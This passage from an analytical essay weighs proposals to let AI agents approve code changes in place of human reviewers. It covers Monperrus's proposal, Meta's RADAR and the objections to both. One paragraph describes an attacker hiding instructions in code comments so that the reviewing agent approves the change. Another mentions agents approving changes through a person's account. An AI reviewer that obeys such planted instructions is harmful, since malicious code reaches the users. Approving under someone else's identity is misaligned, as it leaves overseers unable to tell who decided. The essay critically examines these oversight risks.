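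The third option is to let automated systems approve changes openly and hold the organisation liable for the results. Romanchuk and Bondar warn that the necessary legal rules hardly exist. They also say that this option formalises the responsibility vacuum instead of closing it, because there is still nobody who understands the individual decision. But at least people reading the record would no longer be led to think that somebody did.

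Meta has adopted a similar approach for part of its code. According to DX's *What are code reviews even for*, its RADAR system merged over 331,000 low- and medium-risk changes after automated review, while riskier changes went to people. The median completion time for the changes RADAR merged was about 70% shorter than for other changes. DX reports that they were reverted about a third as often as usual, while the figure given earlier was one-thirteenth. Either rate could be low because RADAR merged only the less risky changes.

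### Replacing human inspection with agents

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) proposes making automated approval the default. An agent that did not write the code would review each change, and people would step in only if the agent was uncertain or the change crossed a set risk threshold. Human approval would still be required for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

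He first argues that the usual arrangement, in which agents write code and people review it, is a dead end. Reviewers can't keep up with the volume, and they approve agents' code because it looks right and passes its tests. He also argues that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and he thinks the defects they catch no longer justify that time.

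Monperrus argues from existing evidence and reports no new experiment. To show what agents can do, he relies heavily on SWE-bench, where the best agents solve more than 80% of the tasks. But the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the passing patches, and the benchmark tests writing code, not reviewing it. He also cites research in which automated comments matched the quality of trained reviewers' comments. That is a modest achievement if, as he argues elsewhere, human reviewers rarely find deep faults. In the repository records described earlier, people merged fewer than half of the pull requests that only software had commented on, although this may reflect which pull requests people ignored.

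One objection is that the reviewing agent may share the writing agent's blind spots. Monperrus himself raises this objection about security faults and recommends specialised models for security review. To reduce missed defects in general, he proposes requiring several agents, possibly based on different models, to agree before a change can merge. Suppose each of two agents misses 20% of silent defects and objects to 10% of sound changes. If their errors are independent, 4% of the defects get past both agents, but 19% of the sound changes are blocked. If the second agent instead misses half of the defects that the first one missed, 10% of all silent defects get past both.

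An attacker could also hide instructions in a comment or other text in the code, telling the reviewing agent to approve it. Human reviewers do not have this problem, and Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved it.

Another objection is that a team will know less about its own code. Osmani observes in *Agentic Code Review* that developers used to learn how a system fitted together as a side effect of reading each other's changes. Agarwal and colleagues similarly theorize that automated review weakens shared ownership and knowledge transfer, though they rely on practitioners' accounts, not measurements. Monperrus replies that agents can write better explanations on demand than a busy colleague can, but developers won't learn from explanations they have no reason to read. He accepts that teams would lose informal conversations and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring.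 These also take time, so they would reduce the promised saving.

Another question is who answers for a faulty change. Monperrus acknowledges that legal and organisational rules assume a named human decision-maker, but argues that a team can govern reviewing agents like any other automated check and should address ethical questions when planning software and monitoring it after release. He also wants each agent to have its own verified identity in the approval record. This would have prevented the confusion at Bashi AI, where agents approved changes through Manji's account, but it wouldn't identify a person who must repay the money.

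His safeguard works best for faults that the agent suspects. If the reviewing agent overlooked the partial-refund branch, it would have no uncertainty to report, and the change could reach a person only through the risk threshold. She would then have to decide how much of the code to read herself, with the agent's favourable report in front of her.
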